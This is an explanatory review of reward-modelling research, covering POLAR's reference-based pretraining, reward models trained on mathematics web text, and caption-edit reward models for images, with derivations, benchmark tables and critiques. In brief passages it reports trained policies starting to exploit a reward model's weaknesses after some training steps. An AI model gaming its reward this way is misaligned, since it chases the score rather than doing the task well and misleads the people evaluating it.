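The idea comes from the usual objective for language models, which rewards a high score and penalises drift from the starting policy. For one prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) for the starting policy's probability, and r(y) for the score. Now define a target policy

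π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

average score − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. Taking logarithms of the definition and rearranging gives the reward:

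r(y) = λ ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + λ ln Z

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the starting policy gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8. If their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the best policy gives A with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.64. The log ratios are 0.58 for A and −0.22 for B, so they differ by 0.8, just as the scores do. Each score is 0.62 higher than its log ratio, and this gap is ln Z. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same relationship and points out that ln Z cancels in any comparison of two answers to one prompt. DPO, the method He and colleagues used to train their policies, also relies on this relationship.

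If we knew the target policy's probabilities, we could calculate the reward without asking anyone to compare answers. In practice, we might only have a sample of what the target policy would generate. POLAR uses that sample as a reference to estimate how close the current policy is to the target policy.

Dou and colleagues make this last step informally, but the pretraining loss does lead to a log ratio. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the score equals, up to a constant,

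ln(probability of y from the reference's author / probability of y from another model in the pool)

The network has to infer the source model from a single text, and the denominator is an average over the pool rather than the policy's own starting point. The score also rises with anything typical of the source model, including its mistakes, so a high score is useful only if the reference is good.

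### Fine-tuning on human rankings

Pretraining deliberately leaves out any standard of quality, partly because every standard has an opposite. The standard comes from human rankings, for which staff with relevant expertise ranked three answers to each prompt. The best answer became the reference. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the second-best answer replaces A's second continuation and the worst replaces B's. Most prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which already had two answers for each prompt. GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote the third.

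In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a short, witty summary of the novel *Dune*. POLAR-7B scores an exact copy of the reference at 0.5, a different joke that also fits the book at −6.9, a near-copy that wrongly puts dark wizards in the story at −7.7, and an accurate but humourless summary at −8.6. This order is sensible, and counting shared words would have ranked the near-copy above the different joke. The gaps are less reassuring, because copying the reference scores 7.4 points higher than writing a different good summary, which scores only 0.8 higher than the near-copy.

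### How much of the accuracy comes from the reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that POLAR-7B reached 81.0% accuracy on STEM questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best conventional reward models. Each test question has three ranked answers. POLAR takes the best one as its reference and predicts which of the other two ranks higher.

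The researchers also tested the baselines with the same reference, adding it to the prompt as a "desired output", and reported whichever setting worked better for each. The reference lowered the average accuracy of Skywork-Reward-27B from 72.4% to 70.6% and that of InternLM2-Reward-20B from 66.7% to 64.5%. These models had no training in using a reference. It still helped in some categories. For example, InternLM2-Reward-20B reached 60.7% on STEM with the reference, up from 54.8% in the headline comparison.

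The ablations are a fairer test because they compare similar networks trained on the same human rankings, with and without references. The last column of the table shows the average score of a policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, on 20 benchmarks after training with each reward model. Its average before this training was 56.49.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | STEM | Creative writing | Trained policy |
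|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | 76.3 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 63.18 |
| 7B, no pretraining | 76.5 | 77.4 | 86.8 | 60.76 |
| 7B, no pretraining or references | 70.8 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 59.73 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 62.60 |
| 1.8B, no pretraining | 72.6 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 59.45 |
| 1.8B, no pretraining or references | 63.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 57.60 |
| 1.8B, no human rankings | 66.3 | 66.7 | 64.5 | not reported |

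Every network started as a trained language model, so "pretraining" here means the authorship stage. At 7B, learning to use references raised STEM accuracy by 22.6 points, and authorship pretraining added another 3.6. Pretraining slightly lowered accuracy on creative writing and made no difference on average. Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from showing the reward model a good answer.

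A much simpler method supports this reading. Dou and colleagues used OpenAI's largest text-embedding model, without any preference training, to measure how similar each answer was to the reference. It got 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing, well above Skywork-Reward-27B and InternLM2-Reward-20B in either setting, but its average over all categories was only 65.5%.

STEM and creative writing were also the most favourable categories for POLAR. Across all categories, POLAR-7B beat Skywork-Reward-27B by 3.9 points. The reported percentages fit 84 STEM questions, 76 on creative writing and 13 on reasoning, so some categories seem to be very small. Most test questions came from *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that ranks responses by GPT-4's scores. In a sample of 200 pairs, those scores agreed with human annotators 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, so a difference of a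 point or two in accuracy means little.

POLAR-1.8B's accuracy was 66.3% before training on human rankings and 74.0% after. The first figure is almost the same as InternLM2-Reward-20B's result without a reference, and that model's developers used more than 2.4 million preference samples. Although the paper concludes that the network is not useful without human rankings, pretraining on authorship evidently teaches it something about quality, at least when it can compare an answer with the best one available.

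### What each stage adds to the policy

Pretraining matters much more when the reward model is used to train a policy. At 7B, it left average accuracy unchanged but raised the policy's score by 2.4 points, out of a total gain of 6.7. At 1.8B, it accounted for 3.2 of 6.1 points. References added 1.0 point at 7B and 1.9 at 1.8B. A likely explanation is that a policy in training produces text unlike the answers people ranked, and a network pretrained on the output of 184 models scores that text more reliably. The researchers didn't test this directly. They also don't report training a policy with the version trained without human rankings, so we don't know how much the rankings help the policy.

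The main experiments used four policies and 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. WorldPM-72B was the strongest conventional reward model in every case. Its developers trained it on 15 million preference pairs from public forums and then on UltraFeedback.

| Policy | Before | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
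| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

These figures are averages over the 20 benchmarks. Three chat benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) account for 5.3 points of Llama's 9-point gain. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. Its maths average also rose, from 67.6 to 72.2.

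The references came from stronger models, so the policies might have improved just by imitating them. To check, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies on the same references. The average score fell slightly for InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 7B. It rose from 64.49 to 65.82 for Qwen2.5 32B, far short of the 70.47 that model reached with POLAR. Imitation can still explain some individual results. On AlpacaEval, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5 32B from 37.3 to 75.5, compared with 78.9 for POLAR.

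The reinforcement learning comparison with the baselines has the same weakness as the accuracy test. The researchers again tried putting references in the baselines' prompts, but this made the policies worse, and they reported the results without references. Only POLAR's policies therefore benefited from 1.25 million answers by leading models.

POLAR's advantage in labelling is also less general than the paper suggests. POLAR used about a hundredth as many labelled examples as WorldPM, but about twice as many as Skywork-Reward-8B, which learned from 80,000 pairs according to the paper's appendix. The paper's comparison of resources instead lists 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, which matches the collection behind the later Skywork-Reward-V2.

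The tables give one score per benchmark for each trained policy, so they don't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested for such a peak using reward models that reason in writing before they judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked in quality around step 130 and then declined, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The larger policy may have begun exploiting the reward model's weaknesses sooner. POLAR-7B improved a policy more than four times its size, but that doesn't rule out a later decline.

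### How far a reference goes without a reward model

If the reference matters this much, a trained reward model may be unnecessary. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference and penalises answers that are too short. On pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time when given five references from different language models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model agreed with them 76.7% of the time without a reference, and always choosing the longer answer matched their choice 65.1% of the time.

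Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o gave over 72%, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length. BLEU also did badly on maths, where two correct solutions can share few words.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward raised its average on four chat benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with the Skywork reward model raised it to 45.9. Fine-tuning on the references raised it only to 40.0, which agrees with Dou and colleagues' finding that using references for reinforcement learning improves a model more than training it to imitate them.

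*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a bigger advantage for learned rewards. A policy trained with a strong reward model averaged 30.2 on chat and creative writing, compared with 19.7 for a policy trained with BLEU from the same base model. The higher-scoring policy also learned to reason before answering, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

A conventional reward model can also use a reference without reading it alongside the answer. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train empathetic chatbots, had WorldPM estimate the probability that the policy's answer was better than a fixed reference, and used this probability as the reward. The policy began to exploit the reward after about 4,000 samples, compared with about 3,000 when WorldPM's raw score was the reward. This may be because a probability can't exceed 1, so the policy gains little from raising its score further once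 its answer is clearly better than the reference. Dou and colleagues put references only in the baselines' prompts, so their comparison doesn't test this simpler method.

### Scaling

Dou and colleagues also pretrained five smaller networks, with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss on held-out authorship triples. For a network with N parameters, the results closely fit

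loss = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion, and each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 9%. The exponent for compute is −0.0342, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 8%.

The curve describes how well networks recognise authorship, but doesn't predict how well they judge quality or how much a policy will improve. Going from POLAR-1.8B to POLAR-7B, which was also trained on nearly four times as much text, raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. The trained policy gained 3.6 points with Llama but only 0.6 with InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 7B.

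### The human influence already in the data

Authorship pretraining uses no human labels, but people influenced the models that wrote the text. Developers had tuned the 53 chat models to follow instructions, generally with human demonstrations or preferences. These models wrote only about 1% of the tokens. The base models, which had learned from text written mostly by people, wrote the rest.

The references bring in much more human judgement, as AI feedback does. Dou and colleagues built their reinforcement learning dataset without human annotators, but POLAR rewards a policy for answering like GPT-4o, o1 and the two DeepSeek models, whose developers had already trained them on preferences.

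POLAR also needs a reference for every new prompt. The researchers acknowledge this drawback, and say that in early trials a reference from a different prompt with a similar line of reasoning could sometimes work. *Intern-S1* (2025), a model for scientific work, uses POLAR-7B as its main reward for open-ended conversation and takes its references from randomly chosen leading language models. For maths and other questions with checkable answers, its developers use automatic verifiers instead.

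## Reward models trained on web text with no human labels

POLAR's pretraining needs no human labels, but its developers then trained it on 150,000 human rankings. Fan and colleagues, at Harvard, Cornell and Microsoft Research, skipped that second stage and trained reward models only on web pages about mathematics. The network learns to pick the continuation that actually followed the start of a text. The method would work on any text, but mathematics has standard tests. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* later adapted the idea to image captions.

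### Turning web pages into comparisons

A program joins the pages into one long stream and cuts it into pieces of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each piece become the prompt, and the other 1,024, the continuation, become the chosen response. For each prompt, the rejected responses, called in-batch negatives, are the continuations of the other pieces in the same training batch. The reward model scores every prompt with every continuation.

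Suppose a batch has three pieces of text, one about the height of a room, one about adding fractions, and one about a proof that √2 is irrational. The scores might look like this, with the true continuations on the diagonal.

| Prompt | Room continuation | Fractions continuation | √2 continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fractions | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| √2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

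If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j after prompt i, then

loss = average of ln(1 + e^−(sᵢᵢ − sᵢⱼ)) over all i and all j ≠ i

Each term is the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison. After the room prompt, the true continuation scores 1.8 and 1.1 higher than the alternatives, so the losses are 0.15 and 0.29. After the √2 prompt, the true continuation scores 0.2 less than the room continuation, and this mistake has the largest loss, 0.80. The average over all six comparisons is 0.32.

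A batch of 32 pieces gives 992 comparisons. Fan and colleagues used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 pieces, so one pass in batches of 32 gives roughly 220,000 comparisons.

The chosen response isn't always a good answer. One page in the training data contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot diagonal. The page gives the answer, 16 feet, followed by a request to report mistakes and a list of ten similar problems. If the page is split after the answer, the reward model learns to prefer that list, although a list from another page about boxes would fit about as well.

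The loss also gives the network no direct incentive to favour long or polished text. Each continuation is the chosen response once and a rejected response for every other prompt in the batch. If the network ignored the prompt and gave well-written continuations higher scores, every comparison it got right would be matched by one it got wrong by the same margin. Its average loss could then never fall below ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss for guessing. To do better, it has to judge whether a continuation fits its prompt, which is only part of what people want from an answer.

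### Keeping scores near zero

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix where zero lies, and it keeps falling as the gaps widen, so the scores can drift or grow without limit. Fan and colleagues counter both effects with score centring, which adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.01 × (average squared score of the true continuations + average squared score of the others)

In the example, the penalty is 0.01 × (0.76 + 0.38), or about 0.01. Adding 5 to every score would raise the penalty to 0.55, which is more than the loss from the comparisons.

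Fan and colleagues credit the idea for their penalty to an earlier paper. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used a different formula so that it could combine the scores of several reward models, which only makes sense if their scores share the same zero point. Its penalty squares the sum of a pair's two scores, so a pair scored 5 and −5 gets no penalty. Fan and colleagues' formula gives that pair a penalty of 0.5. It discourages large gaps between scores as well as a drifting zero point, because they don't want a network trained on such noisy labels to give extreme scores.

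### Gains on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark because the reward model must choose among four answers in most categories. Only one is correct, so random choice scores 25%.

Fan and colleagues started from four language models. Llama 3.2 1B reached 33.2% and Llama 3.2 3B 36.2%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 46.2% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 57.0%, but both were already tuned to follow instructions and started with higher scores. By comparison, the 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on curated preferences, scored 74.7%.

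Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported gain, at 7.7 points on average and 16.1 points on mathematics. It must have started at about 28.5%, so training on web text closed roughly a sixth of the gap to the Skywork model's score. The mathematics category has only 183 prompts, so a gain of 16.1 points is about 29 more correct choices.

A reward model starts as a trained language model with a scoring layer whose weights are random. Fan and colleagues tried five sets of random weights for Llama 3.2 3B, and the average score was about 26% (95% confidence interval 22.3% to 29.7%). A lucky set of starting weights is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 36.2%.

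The next table shows how this model's gains changed when the researchers altered one part of the recipe at a time. The standard recipe used batches of 32, cut the text at any point, included score centring, and took its pages from the FineMath collection.

| Recipe | Mathematics | Safety | Other categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
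| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Pages from InfiWebMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No score centring | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

These are the highest gains at any point in training. Because the categories can peak at different times, the version without centring can have higher peaks in every category but a lower peak average.

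The gain in mathematics kept growing with batch size, while the gains in safety and the other categories stopped growing at batches of 16. Cutting only between sentences removed nearly all of the average gain. Fan and colleagues think this is because the sentence-based program discards many stretches of text, which leaves each batch with unrelated passages. When the program can cut anywhere, a batch often contains neighbouring pieces of the same page, which are harder to tell apart. But the sentence-based program also packs the text differently and produces pieces of varying length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of harder negatives. Cutting mid-sentence may also help by itself, because the network can check whether the two halves of the sentence match.

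### Choosing the best of N answers

Score centring mattered more when the researchers used the reward model to choose among a policy's answers. They sampled up to 32 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the highest-scoring one. Centring raised the improvement in best accuracy over the untrained reward model from 2.8 points to a little over 5.

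With centring, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N, then declined, and eventually fell below the accuracy of random choice. Accuracy probably declined because the uncentred model sometimes gives a wrong answer a very high score, and a larger sample is more likely to contain such an answer. A drifting zero can't cause the decline, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

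Fan and colleagues also tested two centred models on competition mathematics, recognising hateful statements, and following strict instructions. The Skywork models were usually better, although the gap narrowed when a more capable policy produced the answers. The 7-billion-parameter web-text model matched or beat at least one of the two Skywork models on competition mathematics and hateful statements.

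### Training policies on the scores

The researchers then used this 7-billion-parameter model, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to train two Llama policies by reinforcement learning. They compared it with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and with a control that used the same Qwen model with a random scoring layer and no training on web text.

For each problem, the policy writes eight answers. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. This puts every reward model's scores on the same scale. Scores that differ only in the third decimal place change the policy about as much as scores that differ by whole points, so even an untrained reward model can have a large effect.

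The table shows the share of test problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Source of reward | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.268 | 0.789 | 0.423 | 0.876 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 0.419 | 0.833 | 0.447 | 0.882 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 0.439 | 0.819 | 0.465 | 0.884 |
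| Web text, 7B | 0.420 | 0.823 | 0.437 | 0.886 |
| Untrained control, 7B | 0.399 | 0.812 | 0.428 | 0.879 |

The web-text model came first in one of the four settings, by 0.002, and beat one of the two Skywork models in two others. It finished behind both for the 8B policy on MATH. The Skywork models may have had an advantage because both were built on Llama models, and Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do significantly worse when its reward model comes from a different model family.

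For the 3B policy on MATH, accuracy rose by 0.152 with the reward model trained on web text and by 0.131, about 86% as much, with the untrained control. This makes it unclear how much of the gain came from training on web text.

| Policy and test | Gain with web text | Gain with control | Control's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 0.152 | 0.131 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.034 | 0.023 | 68% |
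| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.014 | 0.005 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.010 | 0.003 | 30% |

The control was the weakest reward model in every setting, as Fan and colleagues point out on their project page. But their conclusion that the gains come from the learned reward rather than from the starting model is too strong. Training on web text improved on the control's results by 0.021, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.007. On the 3B policy, where the gains were largest, most of the improvement would have happened without that training.

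The added amounts are also small enough for chance to matter. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 0.007 is about nine questions. Each result is the best of five test scores, one after each pass through the training problems, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. Still, the web-text model beat the control all four times.

### Why an untrained reward model can help

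Part of the 3B policy's gain on MATH may come from the test conditions. Its starting accuracy was only 0.268, while LLMBase's benchmark page *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists 48.9% for the same model on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. That is higher than any of the trained policies reached. On GSM8K, however, the starting scores of 0.789 and 0.876 are close to the 77.7% and 84.5% that NVIDIA lists.

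Fan and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, but competition problems often need long solutions. A policy that learned to finish within the limit, or to format its answer so the checking program could read it, would score higher without getting better at mathematics. They don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess.

Rewards with no information have also improved some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

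Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that training can bring out abilities a model already has but rarely uses. They replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens and rewarded the answers at random. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised one model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

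Neither explanation applies easily to Fan and colleagues' policies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards did little for, or even harmed, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the larger of the two policies. That fits the control's tiny gains with the 8B policy but doesn't explain the 3B policy's large gain on MATH.

The control combines a fully trained language model with a random layer that always gives the same score to the same answer and tends to give similar scores to similar ones, so its scores are not pure noise. The layer may happen to give higher scores to answers that are complete or neatly laid out, and a different random layer might do the opposite. Running several controls with different random weights would show whether this one's result was due to chance.

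### How much supervision web text contains

Fan and colleagues suggest that web text may already contain much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences. Their policy results are weak evidence for this. Their reward model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and developers usually tune such models with human demonstrations or preferences. The control has the same starting point, so web text can account only for the difference between the two. They also tested the policies only on mathematics, where a program can check the answers without human preferences.

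The Llama 3.2 3B reward model provides better evidence because it started from a base model that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Training that base model on a mixture of four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, raised its RewardBench 2 average by 6.5 points, compared with 7.7 points for web text alone. The web-text figure is a peak, while the preference-data figure comes from the end of training, so the comparison slightly favours web text. Even so, on this benchmark, learning to guess which text comes next was about as useful as learning from an ordinary collection of preferences. The Skywork model's much higher score suggests that better preference data contain a lot that web text did not provide.

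The two kinds of data overlap somewhat. On a sample of the researchers' web comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the true continuations about 4 points higher on average than the false ones. A model trained on preferences thus also learns to favor responses that fit the prompt. As Yang and colleagues point out, a reward that uses no human judges can still depend on references that people created, in this case web pages.

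Fan and colleagues see their method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback and extend its reach, not to replace it. The saving is large only compared with human labour, since they estimate that using GPT-4o to write and label the roughly 849,000 pairs in ten public datasets would cost about $5,700, or less than a cent per pair.

They also tested the two kinds of data together by training the Llama 3.2 3B reward model first on web text and then on the four preference datasets. The table shows how much the preference stage raised RewardBench 2 scores from each starting point.

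| Starting point | Mathematics | Safety | Other categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Reward model trained on web text | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

Training on web text first made the later preference training more effective, though starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better still. Almost all of the benefit from web text was in safety, even though the web pages were about mathematics. The other categories hardly benefited, and Fan and colleagues suspect the model forgot some of what it had learned from web text when the training data changed.

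## Reward models trained on edited image captions

The web-text reward models learned which continuation belonged to a prompt, a task that doesn't directly test whether the text is true. In October 2026, Yueying Li and four colleagues who had all worked on the web-text paper published *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which applies the method to images and uses harder rejected examples. A program changes a fact in a photo description written by a person, and the reward model learns to score the original above the altered copy.

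### A red fence turned blue

In the paper's example, the original caption describes two brown horses beside a red fence, and the program changes "red" to "blue". The two captions have the same length and style, so only the photo shows which one is right.

The researchers avoided rejected captions written by a language model, because these would also differ from the originals in style and length. When they trained a reward model with human captions as the preferred examples and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones, it learned to recognise human authors. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and it picked captions with more invented objects than random choice did.

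Some rejected captions differ from the original more than the blue fence example does. In one set of 15,000 pairs, 65% of the rejected captions had swapped words, such as colours, numbers and positions. Another 17% ended with text from a different caption, 10% had their sentences shuffled and some removed, and 8% were captions of other images. A program can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

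The reward model itself is tiny. Qwen3-VL, the model family that Robometer also started from, reads the photo and the caption and represents each token as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the 2-billion-parameter version. The program averages these lists over the caption, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to get the score. Training adjusts only the weights and leaves Qwen3-VL frozen. In each batch of eight pairs, the loss compares every original caption with all eight altered ones:

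loss = average of ln(1 + e^(−0.1 × (s − t)))

Here s is the score of the original caption and t is the score of the altered one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the gap between the two scores scaled down.

Accuracy depends on which layer of Qwen3-VL supplies the numbers. With the 4-billion-parameter version, using the sixth layer from the top instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Choosing among the 540 tested combinations of training settings changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 points.

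### Why the rejected captions define the reward

The paper proves that, for comparisons between captions of different photos, the best possible score is

score = 10 × ln(share among real captions / share among rejected captions) + constant

The score depends on the ratio of a caption's share among real captions of a photo to its share among rejected captions of the same photo, so a caption scores well if it is more typical of the real ones. POLAR's loss leads to a similar ratio, with text from other language models in the denominator. Once researchers have collected their captions, their choice of rejected examples determines what the score rewards.

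Suppose nine in ten people who describe the horse photo say the fence is red, which is correct, and the rest say it is blue. We could take the rejected captions from other photos. If 1% of those captions are about horses beside a fence, with the same nine-to-one split between red and blue, we get the ratios in the middle of the table. If we instead make the rejected captions by swapping the two colours, we get the ratios on the right.

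| Caption | Share among real captions | Share among other photos' captions | Ratio | Share among edited captions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fence (true) | 0.9 | 0.009 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Blue fence (false) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

A reward model trained with captions from other photos gives the true and false descriptions the same high score, because both are about horses and a fence. A model trained with edited captions scores the true description 44 points higher, even though a tenth of the original captions were wrong.

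The tie is exact only if the split between red and blue is the same for every photo. Real photos of blue fences have captions that say "blue", so the ratio would keep some information about colour. But a reward model that recognises horses can already reject a caption about a kitchen, so it has little to gain by checking the fence's colour.

In an experiment that supports this, the researchers trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model using only other images' captions as rejected examples. The model was right on 99% of pairs of that kind but only 55.9% of pairs on a general benchmark. Choosing the response that the untrained model gave the higher probability did slightly better, at 56.3%. Training mostly on altered versions of the same caption gave 58.2%.

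The formula doesn't describe the trained reward model exactly, because an eighth of the comparisons are between a caption and its own edit, which shifts the best score, and because a weighted sum can't represent every possible ratio. For a weighted-sum model, the paper shows that each pair moves the weights towards the difference between its two captions, and moves them more if the model is still likely to rank the pair wrongly, so what the model learns still depends on the rejected captions.

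### The comparison with GPT-4o

The researchers used three benchmarks. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-annotated pairs. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 difficult pairs with human-verified labels. The third, MMRB2, also covers image generation and editing.

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the reward model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The two models nearly tied on the other two benchmarks, with 73.3% against 72.8% on the same Multimodal RewardBench pairs and 59.9% against 59.7% on MMRB2.

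The lead on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from questions about hallucination, which here means describing something the image doesn't show. *BaseReward* (2025) lists GPT-4o's scores by category.

| VL-RewardBench | GPT-4o | Caption-trained reward model, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Hallucination | 67.6 | 81.0 |
| Reasoning | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| All pairs | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Average of the three categories | 62.4 | 64.9 |

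Hallucination accounts for 749 of the 1,250 pairs, so Lei Li and colleagues recommend giving each category equal weight, which cuts the lead to 2.5 points. Some of these pairs also resemble the reward model's training data, because the rejected answers in one source dataset were made by inserting errors into accurate image descriptions.

GPT-4o is also an old baseline. On the same equally weighted average, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports 75.0% for GPT-5, and *MSRL* (2026) reports 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Reward models trained on labelled preferences score higher. BaseReward, trained on 2.8 million pairs, reached 80.9%, and a 4-billion-parameter model in *You Only Judge Once* reached 82.2%.

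Asking Qwen3-VL which response is better may also work better than training a scorer on top of it. On MMRB2, Yueying Li and colleagues got 64.6% this way from the 32-billion-parameter model, 4.7 points more than their reward model. *You Only Judge Once* reports 67.1% on VL-RewardBench and 79.0% on Multimodal RewardBench for the same model as a judge, using a different test procedure. The caption-trained reward model takes less compute to run because it processes each response once and generates no text.

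Some of the reward model's benchmark scores reflect the length of responses rather than their quality. On Multimodal RewardBench's safety questions, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The smaller version tended to score short responses higher and the larger version long ones, although both were trained on the same kinds of edits. The researchers therefore compare reward models on five other categories, where the larger version scores 65.8% and the smaller 60.2%. Over all the categories, the larger version scores 65.9% and the smaller 70.8%.

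### Edited captions against curated pairs

The researchers also compared 15,000 edited pairs with 15,000 curated pairs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had made the curated pairs in *RLAIF-V* by asking an open-source model to check each claim in a response, then preferring the response with fewer rejected claims. People agreed with 96.7% of these choices. The test therefore compares edits with AI feedback rather than with expert comparisons.

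Some VL-RewardBench questions come from RLAIF-V, so the last column leaves out the 326 pairs that overlap. All results are for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

| Training pairs | Qwen3-VL during training | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word swapped | Frozen | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| Captions with mixed edits | Frozen | 58.4 | not reported |
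| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Unfrozen, except for the vision part | 61.3 | 72.7 |

With Qwen3-VL frozen, training on the edited captions gave scores 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and 7.5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than training on the curated RLAIF-V pairs. Unfreezing Qwen3-VL raised the RLAIF-V scores by 6.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, which put them about 3 points ahead of the edited-caption scores on Multimodal RewardBench but still 2 points behind on VL-RewardBench.

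The curated pairs evidently contained useful information that a weighted sum couldn't extract. The frozen version got 55% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs right, barely better than guessing, compared with 82% to 92% of held-out edits. Edited captions are therefore a better choice for a reward model that takes very little compute to train, but they aren't necessarily better training data in general. The edited captions were also 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the two sets contained different amounts of text even though they had the same number of pairs.

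### Same benchmark score, different judgements

The paper's central experiment tests whether a benchmark can reveal what a reward model has learned. The researchers used CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text fits an image, to measure how noticeable each edit was. They trained one reward model on the quarter of pairs where the edit lowered CLIP's rating most, and another on the quarter where it lowered the rating least.

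| Test | Trained on edits CLIP missed | Trained on edits CLIP noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
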